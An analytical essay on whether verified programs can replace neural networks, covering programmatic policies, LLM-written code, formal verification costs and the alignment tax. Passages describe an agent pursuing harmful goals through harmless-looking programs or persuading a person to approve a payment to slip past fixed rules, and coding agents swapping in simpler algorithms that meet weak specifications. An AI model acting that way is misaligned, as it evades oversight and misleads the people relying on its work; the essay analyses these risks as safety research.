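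The neural driver was essential to the search. Without it, the best program took more than two minutes per lap on the easier track, and the search found no program that could finish the harder one within its 12-hour limit. With the network's help, the program took 1:02 on the easier track, 13% slower than the network's 0:54, and 2:39 on the harder one, 45% slower than the network's 1:50. These results fit Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that networks help with learning, but not their claim that nothing is lost when a program then replaces the network.

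The program for the accelerator fits in a few lines and uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. Verma and colleagues proved that when the engine-speed readings barely change, the accelerator setting can't change by more than a fixed amount, but they did not prove that the car stays on the track.

Verma and colleagues also tested both drivers on four tracks that neither had trained on. The program, though slower, finished all four, while the network crashed on every one.

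### Do programs generalize better?

This result and others like it led many researchers to conclude that programs work better than networks in situations not seen in training. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, found the same with Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up markers. Their system, LEAPS, first learns from 35,000 random programs how to turn a program into a list of numbers and back, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar lists. For a new task, it tries many lists, runs the corresponding programs, and moves its search towards the lists whose programs earn the most reward.

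LEAPS beat every neural policy on three of six tasks, tied with the best on two, and lost on the sixth, 0.45 to 0.90. After training on grids no larger than 12 × 12 cells, its programs for climbing stairs and escaping a maze also worked perfectly on a 100 × 100 grid, where the neural policies scored almost nothing. Volunteers with a basic understanding of programming made three edits to each of three flawed programs, which raised the average reward by 97%.

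Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, repeated several of these comparisons and gave the networks a fairer chance. They suspected that the racing program survived new tracks because it drove slowly, so they changed the reward to make the network more cautious:

| Track | Original network | Program | Cautious network |
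|---|---|---|---|
| Easier training track | 0:54 | 1:01 | 1:17 |
| New track 1 | crashed | 1:40 | 1:48 |
| New track 2 | crashed | 1:51 | 1:54 |
| Harder training track | 1:49 | 2:38 | 2:24 |
| New track 3 | crashed | 3:16 | 3:13 |
| New track 4 | crashed | 3:19 | 2:46 |

The cautious network's times are averages over successful runs only. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to finish the easier training track, and about 70% to 75% of those also finished its two new tracks. Only four of 15 learned the harder track, but all four also finished both of its new tracks. The network does have an advantage on the harder tracks, but training one that succeeds takes several attempts.

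A simple network that saw only the cells around the robot and the robot's last action got a perfect score on the 100 × 100 grid in four of five Karel tasks, while LEAPS did so in two. A short program has to ignore most of its inputs, and a network seems to generalize about as well once researchers remove those inputs.

Two results still partly favour programs. When the task was to leave a tight parking space, networks succeeded in 86% of training cases but only 18% of tighter ones, while a small program fell from 26% to 16%. The program was worse on average in both settings, but two of its 30 versions solved every test case, which no network did. Rajabpour and colleagues also designed a maze with few walls, in which an agent has to remember where it has been. Networks scored about 0.1, while a program written by a language model solved mazes of any size. It used breadth-first search, a textbook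 method that explores all the nearest cells before moving further out. But the method assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, so the program had an easier task than a robot in a real maze would.

Programs therefore have no general advantage over neural networks in conditions they weren't trained on. They differ in that people can edit them and computers can prove things about them, but they perform worse on the harder tasks.

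### Programs that language models write

The maze program came from FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented as the first system to make discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model. FunSearch searches for a program directly instead of training a policy and then copying it. It keeps a collection of programs, shows the language model some of the best ones, and asks for a new version. A separate program, the evaluator, runs and scores each new version, and the good ones join the collection. The language model's weights never change, and only the winning program is needed after the search.

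Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied FunSearch to bin packing in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a box before the next appears. The usual rule puts an item into the fullest box that still has room. In one test with 5,000 items, this rule used about 4% more boxes than the theoretical minimum, and the program FunSearch found used about 0.7% more. The improvement is large, but the comparison is with a rule that people wrote, so the test doesn't show how the program would do against a neural network trained on the same problem.

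Google DeepMind later built AlphaEvolve, which works the same way on longer programs. Google uses it, among other things, to schedule jobs in its data centres. Each job needs processing power and memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its remaining processors sit idle, so it matters which jobs share a machine. In their 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, Alexander Novikov and colleagues describe a function of a few lines that scores how well a job suits a machine. They report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, compared with Google's previous rule.

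They also say they preferred the code to a policy trained with deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, which they considered essential for such an important system. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes choose readable code for ordinary business reasons. But it is the company's own account, and without scores for the learned policy, outsiders can't tell how close the two were.

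The scheduling problem is also unusually well suited to code. A few numbers describe a job's needs and a machine's free capacity, the same decision recurs constantly, and a simulator can score any candidate on past workloads. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies AlphaEvolve's evaluator, and writing a good one can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

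### Code that plays games and moves robots

Language models can also write policies that act over many steps. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote Python programs that play text games. It revised each program up to 256 times, using feedback about illegal moves and rewards. On 16 one-player games, the finished programs then played without any language model:

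| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Python programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |

Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640. Against GPT-5.2 at high effort, which played each game only five times, the programs won three games, lost five and tied eight, so their small lead in the average comes from a few games. The comparison also favours the programs, because the model that wrote them had practised each game over about 90 rounds on average, while the others played without practice. This is the right comparison for a company that will do one task many times, but not for one that needs a system to handle new tasks.

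Lou and colleagues did not try this on two-player games, which they consider much harder. A good player has to anticipate the opponent, which often means searching through possible continuations, and a program that does this would also need its own model of the game's rules. They also left out nine games played in free-form text, such as Mafia, in which players try to talk their way out of suspicion.

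In two-player games, Lou and colleagues used code for a smaller job, checking whether moves were legal. In a chess competition, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. The researchers had the model write a program that checks each proposed move and asks for another if it is illegal. Across 145 games, the checkers allowed no illegal moves in testing. With the checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. Verified code suits this job well because the rules of chess are an exact specification for the checker, but a black box still chooses among the legal moves.

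Code as Policies, which Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google published in 2023, applied the idea to robots. A person gives an instruction such as "put the blocks in a line", and a language model writes a short program that finds the blocks, calculates where they should go, and moves them. The programs did much better on unfamiliar kinds of instruction than CLIPort, a neural policy that had learned from demonstrations. But they rely on other software, usually a neural network, to find objects in the camera image, and on ready-made functions to move the arm. The plan is therefore readable, but the hardest part of vision still happens in the network, as it does in the readable image models.

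### Small errors over long tasks

A policy that is nearly as accurate per step as a network can still be much less likely to finish a task. If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the task succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
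| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone comparing two models on a table of loan applicants would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy. But on a task that requires a hundred correct steps, a model with 99% accuracy per step would usually fail, while one with 99.9% would usually succeed. Results on tabular data therefore can't show that code would perform nearly as well as neural networks on long tasks, even if it lost the same amount of accuracy per decision.

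The formula is too pessimistic when an agent can repair its mistakes. If it notices and corrects a fraction $r$ of them, the chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes finishes a hundred-step task about 90% of the time, as if it were 99.9% accurate at each step. Programming mistakes are often easy to repair because a test fails and the programmer tries again, but a payment to the wrong account may not be easy to undo. Errors also tend to cluster in a few difficult tasks, so the other tasks succeed more often than this calculation predicts.

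Steps also differ in how much they matter, which makes fidelity a poor guide to performance. In an artificial example from Bastani and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy walks left and, just before the end, takes a staircase down to a reward of 300. One alternative makes the same moves except that it misses the staircase. In a version with 100 moves, it agrees with the best policy 99 times and earns nothing. Another alternative walks right, agrees with the best policy on only one move, and earns more than 299. Someone who chose between the two copies by counting matching moves would therefore pick the worse one.

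If a copy of an agent errs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps and any error can forfeit all remaining reward, the expected loss over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$, because longer tasks offer more chances to err and more to lose each time. VIPER's weighting keeps the growth closer to $T$, provided that the tree is very accurate in the critical situations. Someone replacing an agent with code should therefore focus on the few situations where mistakes can't be undone, which are also where a proof is most useful.

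Compounding errors can also favour code. A correct program for adding numbers or checking the legality of a chess move makes no mistakes, while a network that is right 99.9% of the time will eventually make one. Code should therefore do better on a long task made up of exact steps, and its advantage should grow with the length of the task. On steps that need judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's complaint is serious, the network makes fewer mistakes, so its advantage compounds instead.

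### Work that nobody can specify in advance

All of the successful programs above do a job with fixed rules and an automatic score. Much of the work that companies want from AI agents has neither. A software project manager has to deal with a client who changes her mind, a library with a bug, and a colleague whose code works but is hard to maintain. A researcher has to decide whether a strange result is a discovery or an equipment fault.

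According to a simple argument, no fixed program can do open-ended work without becoming a black box again. A fixed program follows instructions written beforehand, so the programmer must either foresee each situation and write a response, or include a general method for working out responses to unforeseen ones. Open-ended work involves too many situations to foresee, so the program needs the general method. That method must be able to learn and reason about unfamiliar problems, and the only systems that do this well today are large neural networks.

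The first half of the argument is sound, but the second half overgeneralizes. A general method can be short and readable when the rules of the problem are fixed. Breadth-first search solves mazes that its programmer never saw, and a chess program can respond to positions that have never occurred. A software project is harder because neither the kinds of things that can happen nor the standards for a good response are fixed. The argument therefore applies to open-ended work rather than to everything with many cases.

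Legg's bound gives it some support, but limits only how short a predictor can be, so it doesn't rule out a very long program that people could read part by part. Nobody has written one that does open-ended work well. Before neural networks became dominant, researchers spent decades trying to build general intelligence out of explicit rules, most famously in the Cyc project, which began in 1984 and encoded millions of them. This history is evidence that the job is very hard for human programmers, but weaker evidence that it would be hard for AI systems that can write code much faster.

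Verifying the program that trains a neural network would not make the network interpretable. Training code is ordinary software, and programmers could in principle prove that it adjusts the weights exactly as intended. But the proof would cover the training procedure, not the resulting weights, which determine the network's behaviour.

### The rocket and the researcher

Tegmark uses his example of Yoshua Bengio and the rocket to show that people already prefer verified code to an expert at the controls.

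A program can take the place of an agent in steering a spacecraft to a station. The program needs a few dozen numbers, such as position, speed, orientation and remaining fuel. Physicists know the equations of motion, and engineers can write a specification for arriving safely. Spacecraft have docked automatically since the 1960s. A program can also react in milliseconds and doesn't get tired, so an expert on board would probably steer worse than the program he wrote.

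But steering is only part of a space flight, and even steering can stop being a closed problem. In 1969 the computer on Apollo 11 was guiding the lunar module towards a field of boulders, so Neil Armstrong took over and landed beyond it. A year later an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and engineers on the ground had to work out how to fit square air filters into round sockets using plastic bags, cardboard and tape. Better landing software could handle the boulders now that people know to plan for them, but nobody would have written a function for fitting the filters. Space agencies sensibly use code for what they can foresee and keep experts available for everything else, so the code does not replace the experts.

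The example also uses the part of Bengio's work that is easiest to write down. The new method for flying the rocket is a discovery, which he can hand over as code, but his usual job is making discoveries. To write a program that did that job, he would have to spell out how he picks a promising question, notices that an experiment is misleading, and decides when to give up. He could describe some of this, but the program would be far worse at research than he is unless it contained a system that had learned to do research.

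So the example supports a narrower proposal, in which AI systems discover how to do tasks and verified code then carries them out. This is close to what Tegmark describes, but it leaves open who does further research. If a neural network still does that research, verified code has not replaced it.

### Settling for narrow tools

One reply is that people don't need open-ended agents for most of what they want from AI. Tegmark argues that "controllable tool AI" could do much of the work of curing cancer or going to the stars. Existing tools lend support to this argument. Google's scheduler, aircraft autopilots and the scorecard for seizures are valuable, and none of them needs to handle open-ended tasks such as writing essays. AI could make many more such tools, including ones that would have been too expensive for people to write. A verified program that designs a protein to fit a given target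 would be useful even if people had to choose the target.

By the reply's own account, verified code wouldn't do the same job as the most capable networks. People, or networks that people don't fully trust, would still have to decide which tool to use, notice when it doesn't fit the case, and combine the results. Some of the value would be lost, because much of an AI agent's appeal is that it needs less of this supervision. How much depends on the industry. A data centre loses very little when its scheduler can't discuss its decisions, but a set of verified document-checkers would be a poor substitute for an automated lawyer.

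### Writing a new program for each case

The other reply keeps more capability. An AI system could write a new program whenever it meets a new situation, so nobody would have to foresee every case in advance. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works surprisingly well in video games.

A language model is too slow for most real-time games. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about six seconds to respond in tests, often too late to save a spaceship that needed to dodge. AutoPILOT lets the model write a small Python program that reads the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds. In one shooting game, the program found the ship by looking for blue pixels near the bottom of the screen and the bullets by looking for bright red ones, then moved the ship away from the bullets. The program can work from raw images only because the game always draws its objects in the same colours.

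Zhao and colleagues tested AutoPILOT on 120 browser games against VISTA, which uses the same model but performs one action per model response. AutoPILOT won 68.6% of games and VISTA won 38.3%. In the 40 games where doing nothing is dangerous, the figures were 62.5% and 16.7%. AutoPILOT's model responded 43 times per game on average, and programs or prepared sequences of key presses carried out 97% of the 681 actions.

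Code now performs nearly all the actions but has taken over very few of the decisions, because the model still chooses what each program should do, judges whether it worked, and writes the next one. Without the model, the programs would stop at the first new screen. A program can call the model for help, and the surrounding software also calls it when a program finishes, when the game requires a choice, when most of the screen changes, or after two minutes.

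Writing programs on the spot also relies on being allowed to fail. When only the first attempt counted, AutoPILOT won 11.7% of the dangerous games, slightly more than VISTA's 8.3%. With up to 20 restarts, it won 54.2%, while VISTA won 15.8%. AutoPILOT learns a game by losing it and rewriting its program, which works well for games but would be unacceptable for learning to dock with a space station. A simulator could let it fail safely, but only if someone already knows enough about the new situation to simulate it.

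This reply is therefore inconsistent with the main point of the proposal, that people should not deploy the most powerful networks. A network that writes every program and decides when to run it is an agent, whatever language its actions are written in. If it had harmful goals, it could pursue them by writing programs that might each look harmless on their own.

Verification could still limit what such an agent does. The AutoPILOT programs run in a sandbox with one processor, one gigabyte of memory and no network access. A stricter system could run only programs that come with a proof that they follow fixed rules, such as never sending money without a person's approval. This is close to the proof-carrying code that Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to require. The rules would be the same for every program, so people would have to write them only once.

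Such rules are much easier to write than a specification of how to do the task well, which would differ for every new case. If the model also wrote those specifications, a proof would show only that the program meets them, and people would still have to trust the model. Fixed rules avoid this problem, but they cover only harms that someone thought of and could define precisely. For example, a rule about payments would not stop an agent from persuading a person to approve one.

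## What proofs add to the cost

Verified code can cost more than unverified code that does the same job because someone has to write the proof, whether it covers everything the program does or only a few fixed rules. The program may also run more slowly, and any later change may break the proof. AI is making proofs much cheaper to write, and the best-documented verified programs run at least as fast as their rivals. There is much less evidence about how much later changes add to the cost.

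### Writing the proof

Bursuc and colleagues built their vericoding benchmark by removing any existing code and proofs from their sources and keeping the specifications. They used language models to translate the specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean, checked the translations automatically and inspected a sample. A model that failed a task received the checker's error messages before its next attempt.

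The success rates that Tegmark cites count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language did noticeably worse:

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus (Rust) | 44.2% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

The rise from 68% to 96% on proofs of existing Dafny programs also compares one model's result with that of several models. The best single model reached 89%, which is still a large gain for one year.

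The models wrote code easily but had more trouble with the proofs. They succeeded less often as their solutions grew longer, and a typical task needs fewer than 100 lines. Arithmetic on very large numbers, which much of cryptography depends on, was especially hard. Even with ten attempts each, the nine models together solved 48% of these tasks in Dafny and 5% in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so some of the proofs were about an easier task than the intended one.

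Models have improved much since then. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of machine-checked proofs in mathematics, four models had solved every problem by the end of October 2026. The three named on the leaderboard cost between $0.56 and $2.70 per problem. Proofs about programs have lagged behind. On *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms with identical specifications in all three languages, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, an older and smaller model, solved 40.3% in Dafny.

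Deployed systems are also far larger than these tasks. Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard* describes Rust benchmarks in which single-algorithm tasks average about 30 lines and tasks from real systems average about 950. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 43 whole projects, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best agent finished 27 projects and proved nothing in the hardest ones. Ten projects were not finished by any agent. Ye and colleagues found that the agents tended to work on each specification separately, but a project of this size needs a library of general results that many proofs can share.

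Some of the difficulty comes from how people use the models. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed that two reasoning models failed to prove a theorem about the seL4 kernel that experts prove in three steps. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that an ordinary coding agent, given a whole theorem and no prescribed workflow, did better than systems built specifically for proofs.

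### An operating system in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Anthropic's coding agent to verify a whole operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix kernel used in teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and was not designed for verification. They proved, among other things, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, even when several processors run at once and the power may fail at any moment.

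The work took two researchers 102 days, or less than one person-year, including the time to build the method. The first proof of seL4, in 2009, took about 20 person-years, including the time to develop the tools. The newer work also uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

The comparison slightly favors the AI agents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who are experts, designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Their theorem also covers only safety properties, so it rules out wrong output but doesn't guarantee that the kernel will ever print anything or that one program can't spy on another.

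The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel, compared with about 20 for the first version of seL4. It is this long partly because it covers the compiled machine instructions instead of the C code. For example, the compiler had replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication, and the proof had to show that this gives the same answer.

### Proofs that prove very little

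A proof is only as useful as its specification, and a proof may take little effort because its specification is weak. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues reproduced a published system that writes programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on a standard set of programming exercises. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no general claim about their result, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results, since the system's designers never asked it to include such claims.

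Even when a specification is required, it may be too weak to catch a wrong program. In one example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only rules out negative answers. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0 and passes verification. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that ties every proof to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. On the harder of their two Rust benchmarks, only 7.8% of attempts succeeded from start to finish.

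So some of the labour that AI saves on proofs moves to specifications. A developer who reads that a system verifies 99% of its code still has to check which properties the system proved.

### Running the program

A proof adds nothing to a program's running time, because it is checked before deployment and the compiler then leaves it out. Verified code can still be slow if its author chose a simple method because it was easier to prove correct. Agents in the study by Ye and colleagues did this, replacing difficult algorithms with simpler ones that met the same specification. A specification usually describes the right answer but not how quickly the program must find it, so a slow program can meet it.

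Proofs can also make programs faster. Programmers avoid clever optimizations when they can't be sure an optimization is correct, and a proof removes that doubt. The verified programs with the best performance records were all written by people who cared about speed from the beginning.

The verified microkernel seL4 has about 12,000 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 microkernel*. A microkernel leaves as much work as possible to separate programs, which constantly send each other messages, so message speed matters most. The developers originally aimed to make seL4 at most 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. seL4's *Performance* page now claims that the kernel beats other microkernels by a factor of 2 to 10 on key benchmarks. On a 1 GHz ARM processor, a call from one program to another takes 372 clock cycles, or about 0.4 millionths of a second.

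These are the developers' own claims, and they acknowledge that independent comparisons are scarce. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, also concedes in *Microkernel Performance Metrics* that the value of testing a single operation is debatable. A contributor to the forum thread *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels* points out that nobody has verified the version that runs on several processor cores. But even if the true advantage is much smaller than the developers claim, verification didn't make seL4 slow.

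Published cryptographic standards define what code must compute, so programmers can use intricate arithmetic shortcuts and prove that they don't change the result. Firefox and the Linux kernel use code from EverCrypt, a verified library. In 2017 Mozilla reported that Firefox's verified version of Curve25519, a routine that helps two computers agree on a secret key, was nearly 20% faster on 64-bit machines than the unverified code it replaced. This comparison covers only one routine, but both versions did the same job in the same browser.

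### Amazon's authorization engine

The most detailed account of replacing existing code with verified code comes from Amazon. Its authorization engine decides whether to allow each request to the company's cloud services, more than a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon replaced the old Java engine with one written in Dafny and translated into Java. The project took four years, and the new engine went live in 2024.

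The new engine is about three times as fast, cutting the average time per decision by 65% across all services. On four of the busiest services, the slowest decisions improved even more, with the time that only one request in a thousand exceeds falling by 85%.

Dafny's standard translator produces slow, unreadable Java, so the team wrote its own. They also wrote each important function twice, once simply and once efficiently, and proved that the two versions always agree. One of these functions checks whether text matches a wildcard pattern in an access rule, such as "photo-*.jpg". The simple version can take exponentially longer as the text grows, while the efficient version's running time grows only with the square of the length. The efficient version takes 220 lines of Dafny, half of which exist only to help the proof.

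Chakarov and colleagues had become wary of optimizing the old engine because a subtle mistake could affect many customers. With proofs, they could remove redundant calculations and stop copying data that would not change. They report that none of these optimizations changed a decision. Some of the speedup must come from rewriting code that had been in use for about a decade. An unverified rewrite might have been as fast, but it would have been much harder to trust.

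### Changing the program later

Amazon's engineers wanted proofs mainly to make changes safer. At first, though, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. Dafny relies on an automatic solver for much of the proof work, and a small edit elsewhere can misdirect the solver's search, so a proof may fail even though the program is still correct.

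Chakarov and colleagues fixed most of this by putting more work into the proofs. They ran the checks in parallel in the cloud, which cut the wait from 30 minutes to under 10, and added warnings for proofs that were close to failing. They also rewrote the most fragile proofs in a way that left less for the solver to prove automatically. In the part of the engine that processes text, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, fragile proof steps fell from 41 to 4. The team says it has since been able to change the engine quickly and with confidence.

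In other cases, proofs break because the program's behaviour has changed. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that adding a new way for programs to reply to messages changed less than 5% of the seL4 kernel's code, but updating the proof took about a person-year because so many other parts relied on the old behaviour. *PROMISE* (2026), which uses seL4's proofs to test language models, notes that people have to keep maintaining those proofs as the kernel changes.

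AI should reduce this cost a lot, since a model that can write a proof can often repair one. If each repair cost $2.70, the price of a proof from the most expensive of the three ProofBench models, an update that broke a hundred proofs would cost $270. That is optimistic for a large system, but even ten times as much would be cheap compared with a person-year. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have also moved their whole proof from Rocq, their original proof language, to Lean. Moving 1.6 million lines by hand would hardly have been feasible, and most software updates require smaller changes.

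On the harder projects in *Vero*, agents that rewrote one part of the code often broke proofs elsewhere and failed to repair them. If a proof is too long for people to maintain, the team depends on AI to keep it working, though it doesn't have to trust the AI because the checker verifies the proof. When an update is meant to change what the program does, people still have to decide on the new specification.

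### Software that people already knew how to write

In each of these cases, people knew what the program should do before anyone proved anything. Cryptographers had published standards, xv6 already existed, and Amazon had public documentation and a working engine to copy.

Even with those advantages, writing the specification was hard. Early tests against the old engine exposed 13 places where Amazon's specification was wrong, and running both engines on live requests exposed seven more. One of these seven arose because the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, which occasionally changed a decision. The proofs could not have caught these mistakes, because the code correctly followed a wrong specification. Chakarov and colleagues spent about a third of their effort on testing. The final version agreed with the old engine on a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) real requests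 before it took over.

These cases are good evidence that verification adds little run time, and takes less and less work, when people can already state the task and program it. They don't measure the work needed to turn a learned skill into code. Google's scheduling function comes closer, because an AI system found the rule, but candidate rules for that job could already be scored automatically. For a skill such as translation, a team would first have to extract a program from the network, which researchers have done only for much simpler tasks.

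The team could then copy Amazon's method and run the program alongside the network. But Amazon wanted its new engine to reproduce the old one exactly, so every disagreement was a mistake to fix. A translation program that disagreed with the network might be wrong or might have produced a better translation. Someone would have to judge each case, and nobody has a specification of good translation to judge it by.

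## The alignment tax and whether developers would pay it

Amazon's verified authorization engine was faster than the one it replaced, so the company had an ordinary business reason to switch. For work that only neural networks do well, such as translation or conversation, verified code would currently be much worse or much more expensive, if anyone could produce it at all. For such work, the proposal depends on its fourth premise, that developers will adopt the code anyway or that governments can make them.

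### What the tax consists of

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up by choosing the safer way to build a system. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the term in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI. Wiktionary quotes Christiano's definition, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". A developer incurs it when an AI that reliably tries to do what the developer wants is less competent than one that doesn't. Yudkowsky had thought of it mainly as time. In 2017 he argued that a careful project would normally take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than a reckless one with the same ideas and computers.

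In an encyclopedia entry for the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, markovial and Dakara count extra developer time, extra compute and lost performance as parts of the tax. If there is no tax, they write, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system, but if the tax is total, the safe system is useless and people must choose between an unsafe system and none. The tax on verified code spans most of this range. Some cryptographic routines have been verified with no loss of speed, while nobody can currently build a verified program that holds a conversation.

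Christiano distinguished between reducing the tax and getting people to pay it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* divides the second approach into persuading individual developers and helping groups coordinate. The division matters because a company may be willing to pay only if its rivals pay too.

Researchers have measured the tax for methods that adjust a neural network rather than replace it, and it is often small. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues tested a prompt that asks a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. On some tests the prompt made small models perform worse but made models with 13 and 52 billion weights perform better. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that training models on people's judgements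 of their answers made them more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did, at a modest cost compared with the original training. They also warned that "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

These results make it harder to persuade developers to use verified code. A developer who can improve a network's behaviour through training at almost no cost will ask what a proof would add. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that such training only makes bad behaviour rarer, so an adversary can still trigger it with the right prompt. This is a good reason to want a proof, but it will mainly persuade developers who expect to bear the cost of the harm an adversary causes.

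### Affordable to build and good enough to use

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two parts. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He points out that doing nothing is quite safe but doesn't help, because it doesn't change what would have happened anyway.

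Microscope AI, one of the proposals Hubinger assesses, closely resembles the plan to extract code from networks. Developers train a network to make predictions but never let it act. They study its internals to learn what it has learned, and people use this knowledge to make better decisions. Hubinger expects training the predictor to be competitive, but says the effort needed to extract its knowledge depends on tools that researchers still have to develop. He considers performance perhaps the biggest uncertainty. Better-informed people may be enough for a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive, but not for decisions too numerous and small to be worth a person's time.

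Verified code has almost the opposite strengths. Amazon's engine makes enormous numbers of small decisions, but no program of that kind could run Amazon. A company that used both methods could leave routine decisions to code and important ones to well-informed people. But it would still have no good way to do work that is too varied for a program and too plentiful for people, such as answering complaints or fixing software bugs, and this is much of what companies want AI agents for.

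Training competitiveness is a problem for extracted code because a developer has to train the network first, as its rivals do, and then pay for the extraction and the proof. It can recover some of this money if the finished program is cheap to run, as the game-playing programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash were. But it can't recover the time, and its rivals can sell their networks while it does the extra work.

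### Does a tax doom adoption?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Verified code will be weaker than neural networks or cost more.
2. At least one capable developer will therefore decline to use it.
3. Users will move to the stronger system.

If all three are true, developers who choose verified code will lose their customers to those who don't.

Verified code is not always weaker or more expensive. Amazon's engine is an exception, and so is AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, which Google preferred to a trained network. Proofs are also getting cheaper. But these programs do tasks that have exact rules or can be scored automatically. Developers spend most of their money on networks that do open-ended work, for which there is no verified competitor.

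The claim that somebody will decline is harder to answer, because one developer is enough to make it true. If five developers each have an 80% chance of paying the tax, the chance that at least one declines is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. With ten developers it is 89%. This calculation assumes that developers decide independently, but they don't. A company may be glad to pay if all its rivals must, and refuse if one of them might not. An agreement among a few developers is therefore possible but fragile, since a single refusal may lead the others to give up too. Open-weight models add to the problem because anyone can download and run them, and nobody can withdraw them. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a Meta model whose weights leaked within a week of the company giving academic researchers access.

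Users don't always move to the stronger system. A bank, for example, may prefer a program whose mistakes it can explain to a regulator. A company that sells verified code can therefore survive without matching the best networks. But Tegmark wants nobody to deploy the most powerful networks, and his safety proposal fails if even a tenth of users keep running them. Competition alone won't replace networks while they perform much better than verified code.

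### Converting a compute cost into a delay

Nobody knows how much more compute verified code would need to do a chatbot's job, because nobody has written such code. The best available figure is for readable networks. OpenAI's weight-sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary, dense models of the same ability.

Algorithmic progress offers a way to convert this cost into time. Suppose a dense model of a certain ability needs compute $C$ to train, and a sparse one needs $F$ times as much. Suppose also that better methods divide the compute needed for any given ability by $g$ every year. After $t$ years, the sparse model needs $FC/g^t$. This equals $C$ when

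$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln g}.$$

A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore wait $t$ years before it can train a sparse model as capable as today's dense one.

Estimates of $g$ vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a yearly gain of roughly 2 to 6 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three other estimates, all about 3 or 4 times. The table also includes a much faster rate, 60 times a year, and a smaller cost factor, 16, the minimum slowdown implied by Gao and colleagues' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip.

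| Yearly efficiency gain | 16 times the compute | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

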